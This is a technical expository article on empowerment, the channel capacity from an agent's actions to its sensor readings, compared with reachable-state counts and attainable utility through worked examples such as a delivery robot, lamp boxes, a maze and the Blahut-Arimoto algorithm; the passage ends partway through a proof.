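# Empowerment as an Objective for AI Agents, Compared with Counting Reachable States and with Attainable Utility

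## Background: agents, goals and information

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent later observes. In this literature, an agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a person, a bacterium or a robot. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment*, a survey of the idea, by asking, "Is it better for you to own a corkscrew or not?" They expect most people to say yes, even people with no bottle to open.

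Salge and colleagues are interested in how people reach that answer. People seem to use a shortcut rather than playing out possible lives with and without the corkscrew and comparing how they end. The same shortcut lets them quickly judge whether it is better to be rich or poor, healthy or sick, free or in prison. Salge and colleagues call the common element in these judgments preparedness. Empowerment is an attempt to measure preparedness, which is itself a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. Someone could accept that being prepared is useful and still doubt that bits are the right way to measure it.

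*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment in response to a practical problem. Engineers usually steer an adaptive system with a utility function, a rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers, and they have to write a new one for each system and task. Yet people and animals pursue some things that are useful for almost any task but are not final goals themselves. Money lets its owner do more things, and high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. Players of the board game Othello prefer to have more mobility, which is the number of moves open to a player.

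These examples all depend on the condition in the title of "All Else Being Equal Be Empowered". If buying the corkscrew means going without bread, it is no longer obvious whether to buy it.

A second reason has more to do with ignorance than convenience. An agent that does not know which goals are the right ones, its own or somebody else's, is in much the same position as someone packing a bag for a friend without knowing where the friend is going. The packer can at best choose things that would help on many trips.

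### An agent with a goal

A model that includes a goal makes it easier to see what a goal-free measure leaves out. The standard one is the Markov decision process. It includes a set of states, the actions available in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every combination of present state and action. These probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so the state has to include everything, apart from the action, that affects what happens next. For example, if a robot's battery charge affects whether it will finish its next trip, the charge has to be part of the state.

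An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), can be pictured as a delivery robot with three states: the depot, a near shop and a far shop. At the depot, the robot can go left to the near shop or right to the far shop. At either shop, its only action is to drive back. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the near shop and 2 when it returns from the far shop. The other moves earn nothing. Every action always works, so each transition probability is 0 or 1. On an icy day, going right might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the robot at the depot.

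The payments are the reward function, which assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The robot has one real decision, at the depot, so there are two simple policies to compare, "always left" and "always right".

Which is better depends on how much a delay costs. The discount rate, usually written γ, is the factor between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Starting from the depot, the two policies earn:

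- always left: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)
- always right: 2γ + 2γ³ + 2γ⁵ + … = 2γ/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so left is better, with a value of 1 against 0 for right. At γ = 0.5 the two policies tie at about 1.33, and at γ = 0.9 right is better, at 9.47 against 5.26. Only the weight on future rewards differs between the three cases. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked out when the best policy can depend on γ in worlds without randomness. Roughly, the layout must allow a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

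The optimal value of a state is the discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the best policy. At γ = 0.9, the depot has an optimal value of 9.47, the near shop 8.53 and the far shop 10.53. The far shop is the best place to be because a payment of 2 is one step away. Swapping the two shops' payment schemes would make the near shop the best place. So optimal value measures how well placed an agent is only with respect to a particular reward function.

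We can add a fourth state to the example, a ditch that the robot can reach by a third road from the depot but can never leave. The ditch has an optimal value of 0 under either payment scheme. The model also allows a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for every step in the ditch. Under that function, the ditch has an optimal value of 10 at γ = 0.9, and no other state has a higher value. For any state, we can choose a reward function that makes it at least as good as every other state. Anyone who wants to rank states without committing to a goal therefore has two options. They can average over many goals, which requires deciding how much weight to give goals that reward being in the ditch, or they can measure some other feature of the state and hope that it tracks usefulness.

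Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, and never for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game. This standard advice also counts against rewarding an agent for being well placed, since that is a subgoal too. The advice seems right to the extent that a designer can write down the real goal, so the case for a goal-free objective is strongest when nobody can do so.

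### Buttons, lamps and bits

Empowerment uses the second option, measuring a feature that comes from information theory. Claude Shannon founded that field with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper about telegraphs and telephones. An engineer who builds a telegraph line does not know which messages people will send, so the line has to work for every message they might choose. Shannon therefore set aside the meaning of messages and asked only how many different messages a receiver could tell apart.

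The starting point is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over all possible values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and an outcome that is certain has 0.

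Take a box with two buttons and two lamps. Somebody presses one button, and one lamp lights up. Suppose first that each button reliably lights its own lamp, and that the person presses each button half the time. An observer who sees only the lamps starts out with 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp will light. Once the observer learns which button the person pressed, no uncertainty is left. The difference is the mutual information between button and lamp, the number of bits that one of them tells about the other on average:

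I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here X is the button, Y is the lamp, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains about the lamp for someone who knows the button. For this box, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Suppose instead that a coin toss inside the box picks the lamp, whatever the person presses. The lamps' entropy is still 1 bit, but knowing the button no longer helps to predict the lamp, so H(Y|X) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. The mutual information is also 0 for a box that always lights the left lamp, because its lamps have no entropy. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result, so by this measure it has no control.

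With noise, the mutual information falls between these extremes. Suppose a loose wire makes the box light the wrong lamp once in a hundred presses. The observer doesn't know which presses went wrong, so each lamp leaves some uncertainty about which button was pressed. That uncertainty averages 0.08 bits per press, which reduces the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.92. Shannon used the same error rate to show why subtracting the fraction of errors, which would give 0.99 bits, is wrong.

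So far the person has pressed both buttons equally often. If they instead press the left button of the reliable box nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits. If they only ever press left, it falls to 0. The box itself has not changed, so mutual information is a poor description of the box alone. It depends both on what the box can do and on how the person uses it.

Channel capacity removes the user's habits. It is the largest mutual information that any way of using the buttons can achieve:

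C = max I(X;Y), over all input distributions p(x)

The reliable box has a capacity of 1 bit even if its owner never presses the right-hand button, and the coin-toss box has a capacity of 0 however its owner presses the buttons. If the left button is reliable but the right one works only half the time and otherwise lights the left lamp, pressing the right button 40% of the time, rather than half the time, conveys the most information, and the capacity is about 0.32 bits.

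Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the set of actions, but not on the agent's policy. An agent cannot raise the empowerment of its current state by choosing different actions there. According to *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), it can move to a state with higher empowerment, or change itself or its environment.

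Capacity also differs from mutual information in how it treats cause and effect. Suppose the lamps light up on their own and a visitor presses the button under whichever lamp is on. Button and lamp always match, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit, even though the buttons control nothing. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whether the button lights the lamp or the lamp prompts the press. The capacity from buttons to lamps depends on what the lamps do when someone sets the buttons freely, and in this case it is 0 bits.

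Shannon proved that a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, and that this is impossible at any rate above it. The sender does this by spreading each message over a long run of presses, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that acts only once, as agents often do. A person who presses once on the box with the loose wire still has a one-in-a-hundred chance of lighting the wrong lamp, and no coding scheme can reduce it.

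### Three candidate measures

An agent's actions can correspond to the buttons, and its later observations to the lamps. These observations may not reveal the full state of the world. For example, a robot without a rear camera does not see a box behind it. "Sensor state" means what the agent observes, as distinct from the state of the world.

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process from which they have removed the reward function, so that only states, actions and transition probabilities remain. That stripped-down model is a convenient common ground for three ways to score how well placed an agent is:

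- The reachable-state count is the number of states that the agent has some chance of bringing about within a given number of steps.
- Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor states.
- Attainable utility is how well the agent could do at a given goal if it pursued that goal as well as it could, and averaging it over many goals gives a measure of what Turner and colleagues call "the ability to achieve goals in general".

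Counting reachable states and measuring empowerment require no goals. Averaging attainable utility requires a set of goals, which someone has to choose. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) draws the same contrast between empowerment and a related measure of how likely a person is to attain each of a range of goals.

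In the delivery robot example, the ranking of states depends on the measure used and the number of steps considered. From the ditch, the robot can reach only the ditch, however many steps it takes. In one step, it can reach three states from the depot (the two shops and the ditch) but only the depot from the far shop. A one-step count therefore ranks the depot above the far shop, and so does empowerment, since nothing in this world is random and the robot can see where it is. The original payments, at γ = 0.9, ranked the far shop above the depot. Counting the states the robot can be in after exactly two steps also ranks the far shop higher. The robot can end up in three states from the far shop but only two from the depot, because both shops lead straight back to the depot.

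## The definition of empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv published the definition in two 2005 papers. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* tests it on grids and a maze. *A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* explains at more length why they judge an agent's control by what the agent perceives. Their 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, extends the measure to agents that know something about their situation.

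Klyubin and colleagues started with a biological problem. A single wrong action can kill an animal, and a population is tiny compared with the number of behaviours its members could try, so natural selection offers little guidance about any particular situation. The researchers wanted a quantity that could guide an individual within its own lifetime. Homeostasis already does something similar in living things by keeping variables such as body temperature and blood sugar within limits. But each species has to evolve its own list of variables, and a measure that needed such a list would be no more general than a utility function written for one task.

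Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as local, universal and task-independent. "Local" means that the agent needs to know only how the world responds to its actions over a limited number of steps. "Universal" means that the same formula applies to a bacterium in a sugar gradient, a chimpanzee in a hierarchy and a person with a bank account, even if the agent grows a new limb. "Task-independent" means that the calculation includes no goal. They also discuss the hypothesis that evolved organisms behave as if they maximised empowerment. They say that the evidence for this is not yet conclusive, but the definition does not depend on the hypothesis.

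### From actions to sensor readings

The definition starts from a loop. The world is in some state r, and the agent's sensor gives a reading s that depends on r. The agent takes an action a, the action and the old state together determine the chances of each new state, and the loop starts again. Three sets of probabilities describe all this:

- p(s | r), how the sensor responds to the world
- p(r′ | r, a), how the world responds to the action, which is the transition probability of a Markov decision process
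- p(a | s), how the agent chooses, which is its policy

Empowerment uses the first two and discards the third. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, the body in its surroundings. Combining the first two gives the channel from an action to the next sensor reading:

p(s′ | a, r) = Σ p(s′ | r′) p(r′ | r, a), summed over the possible new states r′

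Observing an agent's ordinary behaviour is a poor way to find these probabilities. A record of the visitor who pressed the button under whichever lamp was lit would make the buttons look effective, and it would contain no presses of the other button. The remedy is to intervene by setting the action from outside, regardless of what the agent senses. In the 2008 paper, a source of random numbers unconnected with anything else in the system picks the actions. If a later sensor reading correlates with those numbers, the information can only have travelled through the actions. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, repeats Klyubin's comparison with medical imaging, where doctors inject a radioactive tracer and watch where it appears.

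Salge and colleagues accept observational data in place of intervention as long as nothing else influences both the action and the sensor reading, and the reading does not influence the action.

Once the channel is known, the empowerment of a state is its capacity:

E(r) = max I(A; S′ | r), over all distributions p(a)

This is the state-dependent version, which gives each state of the world its own empowerment value. An agent that aims to move towards more empowered states needs this version because it has to compare states.

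### Several steps, and a maze

One step is often too short to be informative. Someone standing in a small locked room can take one step in any direction, just like someone standing in a field. The n-step version therefore treats a whole sequence of actions as the input, and the sensor reading after the last action as the output:

Eₙ(r) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | r), over all distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ)

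The number n is the horizon. An agent with five actions has 25 possible sequences at a horizon of two and 3,125 at a horizon of five. Many of these sequences may lead to the same probabilities of sensor readings, in which case having more than one of them adds nothing to the capacity. This formula is still in use. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls it "potential empowerment" and, like many recent papers, replaces the sensor reading with the resulting state.

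Klyubin and colleagues applied empowerment to a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. The agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it always knows its position. If it walks into a wall, it stays put. Since nothing in this world is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells where the agent can end up. The published values in bits can therefore be converted back into numbers of cells and compared with those for an open, unbounded grid, where the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps.

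| Horizon | Empowerment in the maze (bits) | Cells within reach in the maze | Cells within reach on an open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 | 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 | 61 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 to 85 | 221 |

At two steps, the best cell in the maze is still as good as an open field. At five steps the walls make a difference everywhere, and no cell reaches the open grid's 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. The worst cell allows 11, as many as the middle of a long straight corridor, where the agent can go up to five cells either way or stay put. That is 3.46 bits. (The ten-step minimum of 4.50 bits must contain a small error, since 22 cells would give 4.46 and 23 would give 4.52.)

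Klyubin and colleagues also compared the ten-step map with the average shortest distance from each cell to all the others, which the empowerment calculation doesn't use. They found that cells with high empowerment tend to have low average distances, so an agent that looks only ten steps ahead gets a fair idea of which cells are central to the whole maze. This depends on the maze being much the same throughout. Salge and colleagues point out that a world can change completely just beyond the horizon, and that nobody has worked out in general when the local measure is a good guide to the global one.

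A longer horizon doesn't simply fix this. With 100 steps, the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have the same empowerment, 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they had to meddle in mortal affairs to find anything interesting to do. So somebody has to choose the horizon, and that choice affects what the agent prefers, even though the formula contains no goal.

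### Potential and actual influence

Capacity does not depend on how the agent usually acts, so empowerment measures how much the agent could influence what it senses, even if it never does.

Finding the capacity also produces the distribution over actions that attains the maximum. This distribution can be mistaken for a recommendation about how to act. The 2005 papers correctly describe it as the distribution an agent should follow if it wants to put as much information as possible into its sensor, but agents hardly ever want that.

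In the delivery robot example, a robot that seeks empowerment behaves very differently from one that follows the distribution attaining it. From the depot, with a horizon of two steps, the robot can end up either back at the depot, by way of one of the shops, or in the ditch. That gives 1 bit, and under the distribution that attains it, the robot takes the road to the ditch half the time. A robot that seeks empowerment instead compares the empowerment of the places it could go next. Each shop has a two-step empowerment of 1.58 bits, for its three possible end states, and the ditch has 0, so the robot drives to a shop and always avoids the ditch.

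Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, write out the second calculation. For each action available now, the agent averages the empowerment of the states that action could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. It then takes the action with the highest average. The agent uses the capacity-attaining distribution only to compute the empowerment of each future state, and may never act on it.

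### Control that the agent can perceive

The channel ends at the agent's own sensor, so an effect that the agent cannot perceive does not count. *A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* gives the example of a patient who can make a particular neuron fire at will. A neurosurgeon may notice this, but if the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

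The paper defines control this narrowly because, without a point of view, it is unclear which results count as different. For example, someone can turn the page of a book with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the page visible afterwards counts, but different results if everything the reader sees and feels on the way counts too. Using the agent's own sensors settles which results are different without appealing to a "god's eye view" of the world.

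The path from action to sensor reading has two parts, from the action to the world and from the world to the sensor. Capdepuy shows that empowerment can never exceed the capacity of either part, because information lost in the first can't reappear in the second. Empowerment may also be far below both capacities. Capdepuy mentions an agent that can see but can act only by making sounds. It has no empowerment because it can't see those sounds.

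Klyubin and colleagues tested the role of perception by putting a box in one cell of an unbounded grid. The box was either fixed or pushable, and the agent either could or could not perceive it. All empowerment values are for five steps.

- If the box is fixed, it blocks some paths, and empowerment falls slightly near it, to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. Perceiving the box makes no difference, because its position never changes.
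- If the agent can push the box but doesn't perceive it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.
- If the agent can push the box and does perceive it, empowerment rises near the box, to as much as 7.79 bits. Different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places, and there are about 220 combinations of positions that the agent can bring about and tell apart.

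The agent has exactly the same physical power over the box in the last two cases.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it equals both H(A) − H(A|S) and H(S) − H(S|A). The subtracted terms do not count towards empowerment. Chen and Prokopenko call H(A|S) the "unperceivable actions" and give the example of pushing a box the agent cannot see. They call H(S|A) unactionable sensory information, meaning whatever the agent senses but cannot affect.

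Some papers measure the channel to the state of the world, and others measure the channel to the sensor. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) shows that, in worlds without randomness, the sensor version is never larger, and the two are equal only if the sensor gives a different reading for each end state that the agent would use. Designers often choose the sensor to suit their purpose. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the "sensor" is a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. This choice can supply much of what looks like the agent's goal. For example, a robot whose sensor covers only its own position will try to stay free to move, but the same robot will stay near a box if its sensor covers the box instead.

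### What the agent knows before it acts

Suppose the box with two buttons and two lamps also has a switch. In one position, each button lights its own lamp, and in the other, the buttons are swapped. A coin toss has set the switch, and the person at the buttons can't see its position. Whichever button they press, each lamp lights up half the time, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If they can see the position, they can light whichever lamp they like, and their empowerment is 1 bit, though only their knowledge of the box has changed. Capdepuy uses the same example in the form of an electronic XOR gate.

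The 2008 paper calls anything that the agent knows before it acts a context. It can be the current sensor reading, a memory of past readings and actions, or the complete state of the world. Contextual empowerment is the capacity of the channel given each possible value k of the context, averaged over how often each value occurs:

E(K) = Σ p(k) E(k)

Context-free empowerment uses a single channel, the average over all the states the world might be in. Capdepuy proved that the versions always come in the same order:

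E(context-free) ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

Here E(R) is the average empowerment of an agent that knows the complete state. The proof first considers the distribution over actions that conveys the most information through the context-free channel, which averages the channels for the individual states. The same distribution conveys at least as much information on average when it is used in each state separately, because averaging channels can only make their outputs harder to tell apart. Second, an agent that knows the state can do better still by choosing a different distribution for each state. Knowing the state thus helps the agent recognise the effects of its actions and choose which actions to use. With the hidden switch, the whole gain comes from recognising effects, since pressing each button half the time is best in both positions.

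Partial knowledge gives values in between. If a label on the box shows the position of the switch and is right 99 times in 100, someone who relies on it has 0.92 bits of empowerment, the same as the owner of the box with the loose wire.

Capdepuy also gives an example in which an agent can resolve its uncertainty about where it is by moving. The agent is on a line of three cells and can go left, go right or stay. At either end it can reach two cells, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment, and in the middle it can reach three, which gives it 1.58 bits. If it is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, it has only 0.58 bits. But if it goes left twice, it will certainly be at the left end, and it will then have 1 bit without having sensed anything.

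An agent in a complicated world can't keep a record of everything it has sensed and done, so the 2008 paper looks for a compact context that keeps only what matters for control. One test used a Sony AIBO robot dog that sat facing either empty space or a book. It could only raise or lower its head, and it sensed the distance to whatever was in front of it. An evolutionary search looked for a small memory mechanism that maximized the robot's empowerment. According to Capdepuy, the resulting mechanism kept track of whether the book was there, which takes about 1 bit. The robot had been given no information about books, but the book's presence mattered because it changed how head movements affected the sensor reading.

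### Acting on what happens along the way

The n-step formula is open-loop, meaning that it assumes the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In the closed-loop version, later actions may depend on what the agent observes along the way. Most work uses the open-loop version because it is much easier to compute. Salge and colleagues expected this feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, though they note an example from Capdepuy in which it raises empowerment.

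Feedback makes no difference if the world has no randomness and the agent knows where it starts, because the agent then learns nothing new along the way. Feedback does matter in the example of the box with the hidden switch if the person presses twice while the switch stays in the same position. Measured only by which lamp the second press lights, open-loop empowerment is 0 bits, because any pair of presses fixed in advance leaves the two lamps equally likely. A person who sees which lamp the first press lights can tell how the switch is set and then light either lamp at will, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

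Feedback requires a different formula, because mutual information counts influence in both directions. Suppose that one of two lamps lights up at random, ten times in a row, and that before each flash someone presses the button under the lamp that lit last. Nine of the ten presses copy earlier flashes, so the sequence of presses and the sequence of flashes share 9 bits of mutual information, even though the presses have no effect on the lamps.

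Capdepuy therefore used directed information, which James Massey had introduced in 1990 for communication channels with feedback. For actions A₁, …, Aₙ, each followed by an observation O₁, …, Oₙ, it is

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, n

Each term measures how much information the actions up to that point provide about one observation, beyond what the earlier observations provide. For the person who copies the lamps, every term is 0. Massey and a co-author later proved that mutual information is the sum of the directed information from actions to observations and a matching term for the opposite direction, so all 9 bits flow from the lamps to the person. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy can achieve, including policies that respond to observations. If the agent ignores what it observes, directed information and mutual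 information are equal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this version for people, since a person watches what happens while acting. They measure the channel to the whole trajectory of states, not just the last one. The result is at least as large as the original measure, because the allowed policies include fixed action sequences and the trajectory includes the last state.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) generalise directed information further, so that any stretch of actions can be compared with any stretch of observations. This version can measure, for example, how much an agent's actions on Monday can influence what it observes on Thursday. They also take the maximum over an explicit set of agents. The set is a natural place to record limits on memory and computing power, because excluding agents that exceed those limits can lower empowerment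 but never raise it. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents the definitions of Klyubin, Capdepuy and Abel as successive extensions of one idea.

The 2005 definition is not quite a special case of the one by Abel and colleagues, although they state that theirs reduces to it for open-loop agents that start at the first step. Their proof uses all the observations up to step n, while the 2005 definition uses only the last. This changes the result for two presses on the box with the hidden switch. The second lamp alone gives 0 bits, but the two lamps together give 1 bit even without feedback, because they are the same exactly when the two presses were the same. So a closed-loop value and an open-loop value from different papers may differ for reasons unrelated to feedback.

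Abel and colleagues' main contribution is to pair empowerment with plasticity, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. Since the agent's actions are the world's inputs and the agent's observations are the world's outputs, the agent's empowerment is the world's plasticity, and vice versa. They illustrate the difference with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the last room, the lever always works, so the mouse controls the light but learns nothing from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

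They prove that this trade-off is general. Over a given stretch of actions and a given stretch of observations, the sum of empowerment and plasticity cannot exceed the smaller of the two stretches' information capacities. Each capacity is the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of possible actions or observations at each step. (The published formula counts one step too few in each stretch, so taken literally it would rule out any empowerment over a single step.) The theorem is about a particular agent with a particular policy, so "empowerment" here means the influence that the agent actually has. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent in a highly empowered state has to stop learning, since the agent could keep its options open and spend its time observing.

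### Computing the capacity of a noisy channel

In the maze, finding empowerment is a matter of counting cells. With noise, someone has to find the best distribution over actions, and there is usually no formula for it. The standard method is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972. It starts with any distribution that gives every action some chance, such as equal chances for all, and then repeats three steps:

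1. Work out how likely each sensor reading is overall, q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a).
2. For each action, work out how far its results differ from that overall picture, d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / q(s)].
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

The number d(a) measures, in bits, how distinctive an action's results are. The algorithm raises the probability of actions with distinctive results and lowers it for actions whose results resemble those of the others. The average of d(a), weighted by p(a), is the mutual information for the current distribution. An action that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, so the algorithm must start with a positive probability for every action.

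In the box whose right button works only half the time and otherwise lights the left lamp, choosing the two buttons with equal probability gives q = 0.75 for the left lamp and q = 0.25 for the right. For the left button, d = log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415. For the right button, d = ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25) = 0.208. The mutual information is the average of the two d values, 0.311 bits.

The left button's results are more distinctive, so it gains weight. Its new weight is 0.5 × 2^0.415 = 0.667, and that of the right button is 0.5 × 2^0.208 = 0.577. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.536 and 0.464. A second round works the same way:

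| Round | p(left) | p(right) | d(left) | d(right) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| After 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The process converges when every action still in use is equally distinctive. The table also shows how close each estimate is to the capacity, because the capacity always lies between the mutual information and the largest d. After two rounds, these bounds are 0.320 and 0.359 bits. The true value is log₂ 1.25, or about 0.322 bits, so even the first estimate, which gave the actions equal chances, was only about 3% too low.

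The arithmetic is simple, but the table of probabilities grows quickly with the horizon. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences at a horizon of five and nearly 10 million at a horizon of ten, and in a noisy world each sequence has its own distribution over sensor readings. Researchers have to approximate empowerment for anything much larger than a grid, and in recent work they usually use neural networks.

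## Counting reachable states, and where the count departs from empowerment

People often describe empowerment as the number of states an agent can reach. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short report from a research event on human agency, lists "how many states of the world it can achieve" as one way to formalise the idea, citing Salge and colleagues. Counting states avoids a search for the best distribution over actions, but Salge and colleagues derive the count only for discrete, deterministic worlds, where the possible sensor states can be listed and every action has exactly one result.

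### Worlds without noise

In a deterministic world, anyone who knows the action also knows which sensor reading will follow, so H(S|A) = 0. The mutual information H(S) − H(S|A) is then just H(S), and empowerment is the largest entropy that the agent can give its sensor reading:

E = max H(S), over all distributions p(a)

Entropy is largest when all the possible readings are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one action for each of the N readings within its reach and taking each of those actions with probability 1/N. The result is

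E = −Σ (1/N) log₂ (1/N) = log₂ N

A fixed sequence of actions can take the place of a single action throughout, so the result holds at any horizon.

N is the number of readings s for which some action has p(s|a) > 0. Salge and colleagues print "≥ 0", which must be a slip, because probabilities are never negative. The printed condition would include every reading in the world, so the ditch and the depot would be equally empowered.

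The logarithm rises whenever N does, so in a deterministic world the two measures rank states in the same order. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) write in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* that an agent that knows such a world completely and maximises its empowerment goes to the state from which it can reach the most future states in a set number of steps.

### What noise does to the count

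Suppose that a switch turns a light on or off, but one time in ten it does the opposite of what the person wanted. The person can still bring about two states. The capacity of a two-way channel with failure rate p appears in *Ralph's channel* (2019), a teaching note from Ohio State University:

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the capacity is 1 − 0.332 − 0.137 = 0.531 bits. A 10% failure rate therefore removes almost half of the person's empowerment, while the count doesn't change. At p = 0.5 the switch has no influence on the light and the capacity is 0, yet both states are still reachable. At p = 1 the capacity is 1 bit again, because a switch that always does the opposite is perfectly predictable.

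The gap between the count and empowerment can be much larger when outcomes are random. A person who can throw a die with either hand has two actions and six reachable states, but the choice of hand does not affect which face comes up, so empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that maximised the count would prefer this die to a box with two reliable buttons, because the die has six reachable states and the box has two. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) stresses that empowerment measures the variety an agent can produce intentionally and excludes variety from randomness.

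Unlike a die roll, most noise is only partial. Information theory textbooks use the example of a faulty typewriter with 26 keys. Each key prints either its own letter or the next one in the alphabet, with equal chance, and Z prints Z or A. All 26 letters are reachable. The printed letter has at most log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits of entropy, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains even when the key is known. The capacity is therefore at most 3.70 bits, or log₂ 13. The typist attains it by using only every other key (A, C, E and so on), because the possible letters of these 13 keys never overlap and a reader can always work out which key the typist struck.

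Noise can also raise the count without changing empowerment if the actions' possible results don't overlap. On an icy day, the delivery robot's turn to the far shop sometimes leaves it at the depot, which adds a fourth state to the three it can reach in one step on a dry day. Empowerment stays at 1.58 bits because only that turn can end at the depot, so each result still reveals which of the three actions the robot took. The count makes ice look like an improvement, and empowerment doesn't fall either, even though the robot can no longer reach the far shop reliably.

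The count's other weakness is that it adds a full state for any outcome with a probability above zero, however small. Suppose the reliable box with two buttons has a fault, and once in a million presses it lights one of a thousand other lamps, chosen at random, instead of the right one. The number of reachable states rises from 2 to 1,002, while empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.999999 bits. In a real environment, almost anything has some tiny chance of happening after almost any action, so a strict count would give most situations the same enormous score. Anyone who uses a count in practice has to set a minimum probability for a state to qualify, and the ranking may depend on that choice.

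### States that the agent cannot tell apart

Even without noise, the count matches empowerment only if it counts sensor states. Suppose a robot can park in any of eight bays, four indoors and four outdoors, and its only sensor detects whether it is indoors. It can bring about eight states of the world but only two sensor readings, so its empowerment is 1 bit, not 3. The agent that pushed a box without perceiving it could likewise bring about more states of the world than its sensors could distinguish.

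A very detailed sensor is also a problem. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken, so each sequence of actions produces a different reading, whatever happens in the world. With five actions and a horizon of five steps, there are 3,125 possible readings, so empowerment is 11.6 bits in every cell of the maze, even at a dead end. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one cell to another.

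Noise can also enter at the sensor. If a robot moves reliably around a ring of 26 cells but its position sensor reports either the true cell or the next one with equal chance, the mathematics is the same as for the typewriter. With enough steps to reach any cell, the robot has 26 possible readings and 3.70 bits of empowerment. Removing states that the agent can never distinguish therefore only partly corrects the count, because partial confusion between readings reduces empowerment without reducing the number of readings.

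### How far apart the two measures can be

In all of these examples the count is too high or exactly right, never too low. That is true in general, and the proof produces a useful number that lies between the two measures. For each sensor state s, let m(s) be the highest probability with which any available action brings s about. Then

2^E ≤ Σ m(s) ≤ N

where the sum runs over all sensor states. The quantity 2^E converts empowerment from bits back into an equivalent number of states that the agent could tell apart perfectly.

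The proof starts from the mutual information for an arbitrary distribution p(a), written as an average over pairs of actions and readings:

I = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / q(s)]

As in the algorithm of Arimoto and Blahut, q(s) is the overall probability of the reading s.

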